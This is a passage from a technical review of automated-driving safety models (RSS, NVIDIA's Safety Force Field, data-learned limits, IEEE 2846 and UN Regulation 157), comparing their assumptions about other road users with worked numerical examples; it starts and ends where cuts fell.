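Checking against the lawful set prevented every collision and only slightly reduced the distance the ego vehicle travelled. Requiring the ego vehicle to follow its own rules reduced that distance much more, partly because the simulator often started it too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake first. Lin and colleagues left these rules out of a separate test on recorded city traffic because earlier work had shown that many of the human drivers in the recordings broke them.

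The lawful set led to some defensive overreaction. Without rules on its own behavior, the ego vehicle complied with the ban on unjustified hard braking in an average of 14.3 of 30 time steps, compared with 19.5 for the version that used likely paths. Adding the rules raised the average to 23.9, but this overstates the improvement because braking in fail-safe mode counted as justified and the vehicle spent more time in that mode.

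The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to propose its actions. Checking all 12 possible combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer.

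## NVIDIA's common framework and limits learned from driving data

Separate groups developed Stanford's worst-case game, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) and Munich's legal safety, and their formulas look unrelated. In 2021, Leung and colleagues at NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated cars, showed that a single game can express most safety models of this kind. This common form makes the models' assumptions easier to compare and raises the question of whether those assumptions could be learned from driving data.

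### One game with three settings

In the framework, a safety model has to provide a number for how safe a situation is and a set of actions that each car may take. Stanford's game provides both: the number is the value function V, and the allowed actions are those that don't let V fall. A designer can turn this game into other safety models by changing three settings:

- what each driver is trying to do, and who chooses first
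- which actions each driver may use, known as the control set
- which states count as unsafe

| Safety model | What the drivers do in the calculation | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | The ego vehicle avoids a collision and the neighbor seeks one | Everything physically possible |
| Forward reachable sets | Both seek a collision | Everything physically possible |
| Safety Force Field | Both seek a collision | Only standard ways of coming to a stop |
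| RSS | Neither has a choice | One fixed deceleration each, lengthwise and sideways |
| Constant motion | Neither has a choice | Present speed and steering |

All five measure safety by the distance between the cars' outlines, so they differ only in the other two settings.

The framework helps explain why forward reachable sets require so much room. A check that requires the two cars' sets never to overlap rejects any state from which some pair of actions leads to a crash, so it assumes worst-case actions by both the ego vehicle and the neighbor. The Munich method assumes this only of the neighbor, because it checks one planned path for the ego vehicle.

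RSS is a game in which the cars make no decisions, because each brakes at its assumed rate. Leung and colleagues omit the response time for brevity, but a control set that changes over time could account for it.

They also show how a designer could use the settings to express responsibility. In their example, one car merges into a lane where another is already traveling fast. They reduce the steering and acceleration limits of the car in the lane, because it should not have to do as much to avoid a crash. The merging car keeps its full steering and acceleration but gets a lower top speed. To stay out of the resulting unsafe set, it must leave enough room when it cuts in front of the faster car. In another example, a car's steering limit falls as its speed rises, from the full range at the lowest speed to a fifth of it at the highest.

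Leung and colleagues chose these limits by hand and expected that such limits could eventually be learned from data. They don't claim that the framework shows which safety model is best.

### The Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's own safety model is the Safety Force Field. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) agree with Mobileye's researchers that a car's own actions cannot guarantee its safety. They therefore look for the smallest duty that would prevent all collisions if everyone fulfilled it.

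Every road user has a safety procedure. For a car, this means braking at least as hard as a set schedule requires while holding its course or lane. The model also puts an upper limit on braking, which Nistér and colleagues expect to be the physical limit. A car's claimed set contains all the space it could occupy at each future moment if it stopped anywhere between the gentlest and hardest ways permitted. Before two claimed sets overlap, each car must carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as good.

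Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 m/s, and the schedule requires braking of at least 4 m/s², with an upper limit of 8 m/s². If one car is following the other, it needs up to 112.5 meters to stop and the car ahead needs at least 56, so the follower must brake once the gap shrinks to about 56 meters. If the cars are driving toward each other, both must brake once they are 225 meters apart.

The following distance is the same as in RSS without the response time. With a one-second response, RSS required 103 meters. Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time to each manufacturer, whose car has to send its braking command early enough to offset its own delay. Their check also compares the claimed sets at every moment, not just where the cars stop. It therefore detects a collision in which a follower brakes harder than the truck ahead but hits it while both are still moving, which the original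 RSS formula misses.

To define "at least as good", Nistér and colleagues use a safety potential, ρ, which is zero when the claimed sets don't overlap and positive when they do. If x_A and x_B are the states of the two cars, the potential changes at the rate

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x_A)·(dx_A/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x_B)·(dx_B/dt)

At any moment, each car controls only its own term. A claimed set does not grow while the car carries out its safety procedure, so that car's term cannot be positive. If both cars do at least this well, ρ never rises above zero and they never collide. Each car can check that it is meeting its own duty without predicting what the other driver will do next. The same calculation shows that a follower must brake but the car ahead need not, because its braking would not help.

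The adversary set depends on the safety procedure the designer assumes. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, part of the documentation for its driving software, the default assumption is that every road user keeps its current steering angle while coming to a stop. The alternatives are that it goes straight or aligns with the road. Under all three assumptions, a car driving straight along its lane stays out of the next lane, so the adversary set excludes a sudden swerve. The braking assumption, however, is close to the physical worst case.

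For a pedestrian who isn't paying attention, Nistér and colleagues suggest a much broader safety procedure: "run in any direction you like as fast as you are able". A person who can run at 3 m/s would then claim a circle of 6-meter radius after two seconds, compared with the 50 centimeters in Mobileye's example. A car that applied this to everyone on a busy sidewalk would probably freeze, so the designer still has to decide which pedestrians count as inattentive.

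The Safety Force Field also keeps traffic law out of collision avoidance. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light, the car must brake, even if it can no longer avoid the collision. Nistér and colleagues argue that emergency braking should not depend on whether the car has correctly recognized a sign or a traffic light. The Munich method does include traffic rules, and it needed more of them to prevent unnecessary interventions. Because the Safety Force Field leaves these rules out, a car could drive into a junction, stop there and block traffic without violating it. NVIDIA therefore uses a separate layer of software to decide when to yield.

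Nistér and colleagues claim that the Safety Force Field also has an advantage in congested traffic. A car pushing diagonally into a slow lane is temporarily too close to the car behind it both lengthwise and sideways. A model such as RSS, which requires at least one of these distances to be safe, would forbid the maneuver. The Safety Force Field can allow it because it considers both directions together.

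The similarities between RSS and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field led to a public dispute. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses NVIDIA of imitating RSS, which Mobileye had published in 2017. Both models make the follower responsible for keeping its distance, treat right of way as something given and not taken, and promise no collisions if everyone complies. They do differ in the common framework, where RSS uses a single braking action for each car while the Safety Force Field checks a range of them. But both exclude the hostile swerve because their designers decided it was unreasonable to expect one.

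### Learning limits from safe driving

In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) tried to replace that judgment with data. They still assumed a hostile neighboring vehicle, as in the worst-case game, but used recordings of safe driving to limit what it could do.

They express the limit with a barrier function, which restricts how fast a car may approach danger. Suppose the closing speed, in meters per second, may be at most half the gap in meters. A car 20 meters from an obstacle may approach at up to 10 m/s, and at 10 meters it must have slowed to 5 m/s. A car that always obeys this limit never reaches the obstacle. A more aggressive driver would have a constant larger than one half and would brake later.

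In the highway study, the barrier function is

b = Δx²/5.4² + Δy²/2.4² − 1

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the two cars along and across the road, in meters. The function is zero on an ellipse around the car and positive outside it. Because drivers control their acceleration and not their speed directly, the rule has two parts. The quantity ψ = db/dt + p₁·b must not fall below zero, and to keep it there, the cars' accelerations and steering must satisfy dψ/dt + p₂·ψ ≥ 0. The recordings determine the constants p₁ and p₂.

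The fitting assumes that safe drivers never get into a state where they can no longer avoid a collision. A computer adjusts the constants until the recorded actions satisfy the rule. Very large constants would permit almost anything, so the computer also penalizes a rule that is looser than the recordings require. It caps this penalty for each recorded moment so cars far apart don't have too much influence on the result. The method doesn't need recordings of crashes or near misses, which are rare, although it can use them.

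Leung and colleagues trained the highway version on a traffic weave, the kind of maneuver Stanford tested. They assumed that a driver can't directly observe the other car's steering and acceleration, so they used a neural network to estimate a range for them. The fitting used the worst value within three standard deviations of the average.

### Who has to avoid the crash

The learned rule applies to the two cars jointly, so one car can break it unless the other compensates. In the game, the order in which the drivers choose determines which one must compensate.

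For illustration, let e be the ego vehicle's sideways acceleration away from the neighbor and n the neighbor's acceleration away from the ego vehicle, each between −4 and 4 m/s². Suppose the joint rule is e + n ≥ 0, and safety improves at the rate e + 2n. If the ego vehicle chooses first, it does best by swerving toward the neighbor at 4 m/s². The rule then forces the neighbor to swerve away equally hard, and safety improves at a rate of 4. The calculation would therefore favor reckless driving that relies on the neighbor to get out of the way.

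If the neighbor chooses first, it can swerve toward the ego vehicle at 4 m/s², because the ego vehicle can still satisfy the rule by swerving away. Safety then falls at a rate of 4. Leung and colleagues prove that letting the neighbor choose first is never less cautious under a joint rule of this kind. Without such a rule, the player who chooses second has the advantage.

Leung and colleagues therefore let the neighbor choose first. It may do the worst thing it can, provided it leaves the ego vehicle at least one action that satisfies the rule. They call this the worst-case responsible policy. It puts the burden of avoiding a crash on the ego vehicle, but still assumes that the neighbor won't make this impossible.

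### How much the learned limits changed

Leung and colleagues compared four safety models over a grid of possible states for two cars, looking two seconds ahead. In the "both brake" model, each car brakes as hard as it can without steering. The table gives percentages of the whole grid.

| Safety model | Unsafe in the worst-case game, safe here | Safe in the worst-case game, unsafe here | Total unsafe |
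|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | n/a | n/a | 10.92% |
| Learned limits | 1.30% | 0.15% | 9.77% |
| Both brake | 1.52% | 2.52% | 11.92% |
| Constant motion | 1.49% | 2.79% | 12.22% |

The learned model marked as safe about an eighth of the states that the worst-case game marked unsafe. It probably added the other 0.15% because the rule restricts the ego vehicle too, which removes a few of its ways to escape. The last two models added much more because they don't let the ego vehicle steer out of danger.

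The reduction from 10.92% to 9.77% may affect states that cars encounter all the time, even though it seems small. With the ego vehicle at 18 m/s and the neighbor at 25 m/s, both driving straight, the worst-case unsafe set included cars alongside in the next lane, while the learned unsafe set was much narrower. Stanford's X1 swerved away from a harmless neighbor in this situation.

The percentages also give equal weight to every state, however unusual. The grid included headings up to 72 degrees to either side, but cars on a highway rarely point more than a few degrees from the direction of the road. Headings within 5 degrees of that direction for both cars make up only about 0.5% of the possible combinations. A model could therefore classify most ordinary highway driving differently with little effect on the total.

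Leung and colleagues also applied the models to recordings of real traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. A positive score means the moment is safe by the model's definition, and a higher score means a larger safety margin.

| Safety model | Lowest score | 5th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Learned limits | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 | 4.42 |
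| Both brake | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 | 4.96 |
| Constant motion | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 | 4.52 |

The model in which both cars brake marked more of the grid unsafe than the worst-case game did, yet it classified every recorded moment as safe. This confirms that the share of the grid a model marks unsafe is a poor guide to how cautious the model will be in traffic.

The learned model's scores are less encouraging than the picture of its narrower set. In the most dangerous recorded moments, they were almost the same as the worst-case game's. They were higher, meaning safer, mainly when there was already plenty of room, where the difference matters least. Leung and colleagues expected every moment to count as safe because none of the recorded cars collided. But a negative score isn't necessarily wrong, since drivers sometimes get through dangerous situations without crashing. The published scores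 don't show how many moments fell below zero, so it's unclear from them whether the learned limits would have prevented many needless interventions. Leung and colleagues had not yet used the model to control a car.

### What safe recordings leave out

Recordings of safe driving contain few dangerous acts, so a model fitted to them may exclude behavior that is merely rare. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 encounters between neighboring cars and no sudden swerves. The true rate of swerves could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that passes 1,000 others a day would meet a swerve every three or four days on average.

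The barrier function offers some protection because it doesn't simply limit the neighbor to recorded actions. A distant neighbor may swerve violently in the game, since the ego vehicle has time to respond. But the model excludes any action to which the ego vehicle would have no acceptable response. Those actions are likely to have the worst consequences if a real driver takes them, and the model offers no protection against them.

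Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if a driver breaks the learned rule, and they suggest adding a separate detector for unusual events. In their earlier paper on the common framework, they also noted that recordings show what drivers did but not which other actions would have been acceptable. They proposed asking people to judge how safe a situation was and what the drivers should have done instead. They also proposed adjusting the safety model for visibility and road grip, because a maneuver that is reasonable on a clear day may be reckless in fog or on ice.

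### Widening the set when a driver surprises the car

Another approach is to start with a narrow prediction and widen it if the driver departs from it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for a small drone flying around a person. A common way to predict people's movements is to assume that they act rationally to reach some goal. If someone seems irrational, the model is probably wrong about what that person is doing, so the drone lowers its confidence in the model and makes its predictions more uncertain.

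*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combined this with the worst-case game. In its model, a driver can act as a leader, who expects the automated car to make room, or as a follower, who makes room for it. The probability that the driver follows a path is proportional to e^(βR), where R measures how well that path serves the driver's goals and β is the driver's apparent rationality. The driver almost always takes the best path when β is large, and all paths are equally likely when β is zero.

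The car watches the driver and updates its estimates of β and of the driver's role. It discards paths with probability below a threshold, finds the most extreme steering and acceleration in the rest, and solves the game with those extremes as limits. If the driver behaves as a follower, the limits tighten and the car can merge ahead. If neither role explains the driver's behavior, β falls, every path becomes plausible again, and the game returns to the full worst case. In simulation and on recorded traffic, this was less restrictive than always guarding against the full worst case.

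*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) made the adjustment continuous and applied it to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each action. The car divides the variance by a confidence value β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1, so lower confidence widens the range of predicted actions.

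This can happen quickly. Suppose the network predicts zero acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the minimum β is 0.25, which doubles the standard deviation. The car initially assigns equal probability to high and low confidence. If the driver then accelerates at 3 m/s², the probability of low confidence rises from 50% to about 94%. β falls to 0.3, and the range of actions the car guards against becomes about 80% wider.

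In Nakamura and Bansal's simulated example, another driver made an unexpected U-turn at an intersection. Without the confidence adjustment, the ego vehicle recognized the turn too late and crashed. With it, the ego vehicle detected the possible collision 2 seconds earlier and stopped before the stop line.

The two methods differ in how far they can widen the set of behavior they consider. Tian's can widen it back to everything physically possible, while Nakamura and Bansal's stops at the minimum β chosen by the designer. Nakamura and Bansal also use forward reachable sets, which leave out the ego vehicle's later reactions. Both methods share a weakness with Munich's treatment of lawbreakers, because they widen the set only after the driver has done something unexpected. A U-turn takes several seconds and gives early evidence, but a sudden swerve from the next lane may give no such warning.

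### Starting small and learning on the road

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the car records each neighboring vehicle's accelerations and draws the smallest ellipse that contains them, instead of using a learned model of human driving. The adversary set includes every acceleration inside the ellipse. When a neighboring vehicle's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the ellipse expands to include it.

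The researchers deliberately started with an ellipse that was too small, based on accelerations of at most 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it. The planner computes two paths for the next four seconds. One assumes that neighbors keep their velocity, and the other is a backup that avoids everywhere they could go under the learned limits. The paths must match for their first five steps, or about 0.4 seconds, so the car can follow the efficient path while keeping the backup available.

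They tested the method on a cut-in based on recorded highway traffic. A driver began changing lanes, paused, and then suddenly continued as the ego vehicle approached. The table gives the results of 33 runs per planner. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means a rough ride.

| What the planner guarded against | Planned paths | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
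|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned limits | Two | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |
| Fixed limits of 3 m/s² | Two | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Constant velocity only | Two | 27.3% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Learned limits | One | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Constant velocity only | One | 18.2% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |

With two paths, the learned limits let the car drive 23% faster than the fixed ones and still avoid every collision. But the single-path planner that updated its limits in the same way was the slowest and roughest of all. A smaller adversary set is therefore not enough to make driving smooth. The planner also has to avoid treating every possible future as certain, as Da argued about the Munich method. The single-path planners also used different optimization software, which may explain part of the difference.

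The test was favorable to learning because the driver's first sideways movement gave the car a warning before the dangerous one. Under the initial limits, a neighboring vehicle going straight could move only 20 centimeters sideways in two seconds, whereas a 4 m/s² swerve would move it 8 meters. If the swerve were the first unusual thing the driver did, the backup path might not avoid it. The formal guarantee for normal driving requires more than a full four-second planning horizon to pass between updates to the limits, so it stops applying when a driver does something new.

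Yang and colleagues also tested the planner with two one-tenth-scale cars. When the other car cut in erratically, its ellipse grew quickly and the ego vehicle left more room. The ellipse stayed smaller when the car drifted over steadily, and the ego vehicle overtook more efficiently. The update rule can only expand the ellipse, so it stays enlarged after a single swerve even if the other car then drives steadily.

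### Learning how drivers share the burden

The 2022 method made the ego vehicle responsible for satisfying the joint rule, but in ordinary traffic both drivers usually adjust a little. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) tried to measure how drivers share this adjustment. The paper defines a driver's responsibility as how far that driver departs from a preferred action to keep everyone safe.

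Each driver i has a weight γᵢ. Apart from some small correction terms, the model finds the actions that minimize

Σ γᵢ·(uᵢ − uᵢ,desired)²

while satisfying a barrier function for every pair of cars. Here uᵢ is the driver's actual action and uᵢ,desired is what the driver would do if nobody else were there. A high weight makes it costly for a driver to adjust, so that driver takes less responsibility. For example, suppose two drivers must reduce their accelerations by a total of 3 m/s² to avoid a crash. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first reduces it by 0.6 m/s² and the second by 2.4, or 80% of the total.

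Nobody can observe these weights directly, so Remy and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from up to three seconds of traffic. They calculated the actions the estimated weights would produce and compared those with what the drivers did. The network outputs a probability distribution because the same situation can develop in different ways. For example, an approaching driver may speed up to go first or slow down to wait.

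They used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection and tested how well the model predicted the next second:

| Prediction method | Average position error | Predictions off by more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver does what they prefer | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Learned responsibility (five versions) | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Neural network predicts actions directly | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

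The weights capture something about how drivers respond to each other, though a network that ignored responsibility predicted their movements better. In one scene with three cars, the model gave the least responsibility to the car that had reached the intersection first. It gave more to a car waiting for that one to pass, and it increasingly treated the last car to arrive as the one to give way. This matches most people's intuition, but the researchers had no independent measure of responsibility to check it against. Most of the recorded cars were traveling at nearly constant speed, and two of the five versions of the model learned to give every driver the same weight in every situation.

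The weights depend heavily on the goal the model assigns to each driver. Remy and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to reach 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene, so a driver who slowed for a stop line could appear to be making room for others. A safety model that used these weights would also treat common habits as duties. If a driver regularly forces others to brake, the model would learn from the recordings that the others are responsible for adjusting.

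## Standards and laws that fix the assumptions

Every safety model described so far needs its designer to supply numbers, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might run. Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to choose these numbers. Two organizations have taken on parts of this job. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, has listed the assumptions a safety model must contain. The United Nations has written numerical tests that carmakers' automated lane-keeping systems must pass to get approval in the countries that apply the tests.

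### A list of assumptions without values

The IEEE 2846 standard, published in April 2022, concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behavior by other road users. Slides that IEEE prepared shortly before publication define this as behavior that is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). The definition excludes very little, because with enough recordings even a sudden swerve into the next lane has a measurable rate.

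The working group behind the standard examined common driving situations. For each kind of road user, it identified the aspects of motion that could endanger the ego vehicle and required designers to assume a limit on each. The table gives some of these limits, which can differ for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

| Situation | What the designer must put a limit on |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard the one ahead may brake |
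| Driving next to another road user | Sideways speed, sideways acceleration, response time |
| Driving between two others | For the one behind: greatest acceleration, least braking, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Speed, how quickly they can change direction, response time |

Some of these requirements go beyond the models in earlier sections. RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance and requires little of the car in front. Under IEEE 2846, the designer must also state how soon and how hard that driver will brake. The standard's scenarios include pedestrians who cross against a red signal and drivers who ignore right of way. Munich's legal safety does not account for such behavior until the car observes the person breaking a rule.

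IEEE 2846 gives no values for its limits. One designer could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s², another could assume 10 m/s², and both would comply. IEEE's slides present the standard as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. That seems generous, since risk depends mainly on the values the standard leaves out. The slides also describe methods for checking that a model uses the required assumptions, but set no pass mark. The working group's web page, *WG*, places errors in perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and states that compliance does not guarantee safety.

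### Measuring what road users do

Designers can look for values for these assumptions in traffic recordings. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

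Their software treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, looked for moments that matched one of four situations, and stored the motion of the other road users involved. For each upper limit, they took the largest value in the recordings:

| What they measured | Road user | Cases | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking while ahead of the ego vehicle | Vehicle | 328 | 2.0 m/s² |
| | Cyclist | 132 | 2.5 m/s² |
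| | Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.9 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration while alongside | Vehicle | 2,832 | 1.2 m/s² |
| Forward speed while crossing | Pedestrian | 1,464 | 8.2 m/s |
| | Cyclist | 173 | 13.1 m/s |
| Forward acceleration while crossing | Pedestrian | 1,464 | 6.5 m/s² |

The braking values are far below what vehicles can do, because nobody in the recordings had to make an emergency stop. The next table shows how the braking assumed for the vehicle ahead changes the following distance that RSS requires at 50 km/h. As before, the ego vehicle takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The highest braking value, 10 m/s², comes from a German regulation, quoted in IEEE's slides, that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake no harder than that.

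| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Required gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² (largest value in Aachen) | 6 m |
| 5 m/s² (Munich's test drives) | 27 m |
| 8 m/s² (the earlier RSS example) | 34 m |
| 10 m/s² (German regulation) | 37 m |

The original RSS formula gives a gap of zero for the Aachen value. The 6-meter gap accounts for a possible collision while both cars are still moving, as Koopman and his co-authors recommended. If a car followed at that distance and the driver ahead braked at 8 m/s², the two would collide at a relative speed of more than 35 km/h. The choice among the other three values matters much less, since doubling the assumed braking from 5 to 10 m/s² adds only 10 meters.

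For sideways motion, by contrast, assuming the measured maximum acceleration makes the required gap too large. If two cars could each accelerate toward the other at 1.2 m/s² for a full second and then slow their sideways motion at 0.8 m/s², they would have to stay about 2.9 meters apart, which is more than the space between cars in adjacent lanes. But no vehicle alongside drifted sideways faster than 0.31 m/s, so the high accelerations must have been very brief. Adding that speed as a second limit reduces the required gap to about 0.7 meters, which is a good reason for IEEE to require limits on both speed and acceleration.

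The pedestrian values are high enough to cause freezing. A person who accelerated at 6.5 m/s² up to 8.2 m/s would cover about 11 meters in two seconds, compared with 4 meters under Mobileye's example. A single sprinting student or tracking error can set a maximum. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), a companion to the standard, gathered measurements from earlier research. The slides reproduce pedestrian speeds from it that range from averages of about 1.5 m/s at crosswalks to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection, which is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

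Some limits are lower bounds, such as the least braking to expect from the driver behind. For these, Certad and colleagues' tables give 0.0001 m/s². A driver who braked that gently from 50 km/h would need more than 38 hours to stop. The recordings include many moments when drivers barely braked because they had no need to brake harder, and these moments can't be used to infer how hard the same drivers would brake to avoid a crash. NVIDIA's researchers had the same difficulty with recordings of safe driving.

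### How rare a behavior has to be

A designer can set the limit at a percentile so that one extreme case does not determine it. If the braking limit is the 99th percentile, drivers brake harder than that in one observation out of a hundred.

How often other drivers exceed a percentile limit on braking depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose the ego vehicle follows other cars through 50 braking maneuvers an hour, and the designer ranks those maneuvers by peak deceleration. A driver ahead will exceed the 99th-percentile limit every two hours on average, the 99.9th every 20 hours, and the 99.99th every 200 hours. If the designer instead ranks every frame of video, drivers will exceed the 99th-percentile limit for an average of 36 seconds every hour. That limit may also be very low, because in most frames nobody is braking.

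Using the largest recorded value still sets a percentile, which depends on the number of cases. If future traffic resembles the recordings, the chance that the next driver brakes harder than all 328 vehicles in Aachen is about 1 in 329. For motorcyclists, with 17 cases, it is 1 in 18. To be 95% confident that the largest value lies above the 99.9th percentile, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent cases.

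Most situations also involve several limits. If three limits are each set at the 99th percentile and people exceed them independently, at least one fails in about 3% of encounters. Yet a model that guards against all three extremes at once covers a case that occurs in about one in a million encounters. Independence is unlikely in practice, since a driver in a hurry may both accelerate and steer sharply. The designer therefore needs to know how often the values occur together, which separate percentiles do not measure.

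A driver who exceeds an assumed limit does not necessarily cause a crash, because the ego vehicle may have left extra room or, as in the earlier RSS example, may be able to brake harder than the rule assumes. The acceptable percentile therefore depends on how much spare distance and braking the car has when an assumption fails. A limit that drivers exceed every 20 hours might be tolerable on dry pavement but too dangerous on ice, where the car has less braking to spare.

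### Later guidance on choosing values

IEEE (2025) addressed part of this problem in IEEE 3321, a recommended practice approved in December 2024 and published in April 2025. It covers how to identify which situations and road users matter, find reasonable values, and update them as a situation develops. It also covers how to check the chosen values by measuring the safety model's performance with them against the developer's own objectives.

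In that last step, the developer tries different limits and looks at the resulting driving, rather than asking how often drivers brake harder than some limit. Certad and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rodionova and others that did this with RSS in a driving simulator. The study measured how safety and usefulness changed across the model's settings, and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety boundaries. The weakness is that the simulated drivers are themselves built on assumptions about how people behave.

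IEEE 2846a, an amendment to the original standard, adds situations and kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

The same report lists the eight companies with a vote in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. The group's interim chair and secretary have addresses at Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. The companies know the engineering well, but several of them build the cars that the assumptions will constrain, and pedestrians and cyclists have no vote. The standard also leaves the values open, so each company can decide how cautious to be.

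### The UN's rules for lane-keeping systems

Governments set numbers for the assumptions in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane without continuous driver input. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The European Union planned to cover the approval of automated driving systems by adding the regulation to its list of compulsory UN rules, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

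The revised *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane-keeping systems to drive at up to 130 km/h and change lanes automatically. The first version limited them to 60 km/h. The regulation applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This removes most pedestrians and oncoming cars from the adversary set without any assumption about how they behave. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must still be able to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

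For a car ahead in the same lane, the regulation assumes something close to the physical worst case. The system must avoid a collision even if that car brakes as hard as it can. At 50 km/h, the minimum following distance is 20.8 meters, far less than the 37 meters that RSS required in the example above. The difference comes from how hard the ego vehicle is expected to brake. A car that responds in 0.75 seconds and then builds up to 6 m/s² stops in about 30 meters. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², it travels almost 10 meters before stopping, so a gap of 20.8 meters is just enough. In the RSS example, the ego vehicle is only required to brake at 4 m/s², which is more comfortable but needs a longer gap.

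### When the car must avoid a cut-in

A vehicle that cuts in can leave so little room that no system could avoid it. The regulation therefore requires avoidance only when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference, is greater than

v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is how much faster the ego vehicle is going. Multiplying the expression by v_rel gives a distance, v_rel²/(2 · 6) + 0.35·v_rel. This is the gap a car needs to remove the speed difference if it reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

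| Speed difference | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

If the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster than a car that cuts in 13 meters ahead, the system must avoid a collision. This test does not require it to do so at 11 meters. The distance is measured when the other car's front tire is 30 centimeters over the lane marking, and the requirement applies only if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

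The test also applies only if the intruding car keeps its speed, so it doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The rule about hard braking by the car ahead doesn't cover that case either if the cut-in left less than the minimum following distance.

Such cases still fall under the regulation's general duties. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one. The wording is almost the same as RSS's rule 5. It is much broader than the cut-in test but harder to check, because it gives no numbers.

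These numbers were negotiated. Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirement to a UN working party in February 2020, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that delegates were still discussing the terms of the formula at that meeting.

### The competent and careful driver

The regulation compares automated systems with a "competent and careful" human driver. A risk is unreasonable if it is greater than it would be with such a person driving. To make this testable, an annex describes two simulated drivers. If a simulated driver can avoid a collision in a given situation, the collision counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too.

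The simpler driver can only brake. It notices a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimeters from the center of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². When the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster than the other car, the gap shrinks by 11.5 meters before braking begins and by about 21 meters in total.

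The cut-in test gives the system about as much time to react as the simulated driver takes. The test's 0.35 seconds start only after the sideways movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds, so the system has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and the start of braking. The simulated driver takes 1.15 seconds.

Researchers at the European Commission developed the other driver, the fuzzy safety model. It is called "fuzzy" because it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classifying a situation as safe or unsafe. It first checks whether the other car will enter the lane before the ego vehicle has passed it. If so, it calculates two ratings.

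The proactive rating covers what the other driver could do. Let u be the ego vehicle's speed and w the other car's speed. The model calculates a safe distance and an unsafe distance:

d_safe = 0.75·u + u²/(2·4) − w²/(2·7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75·u + u²/(2·6) − w²/(2·7)

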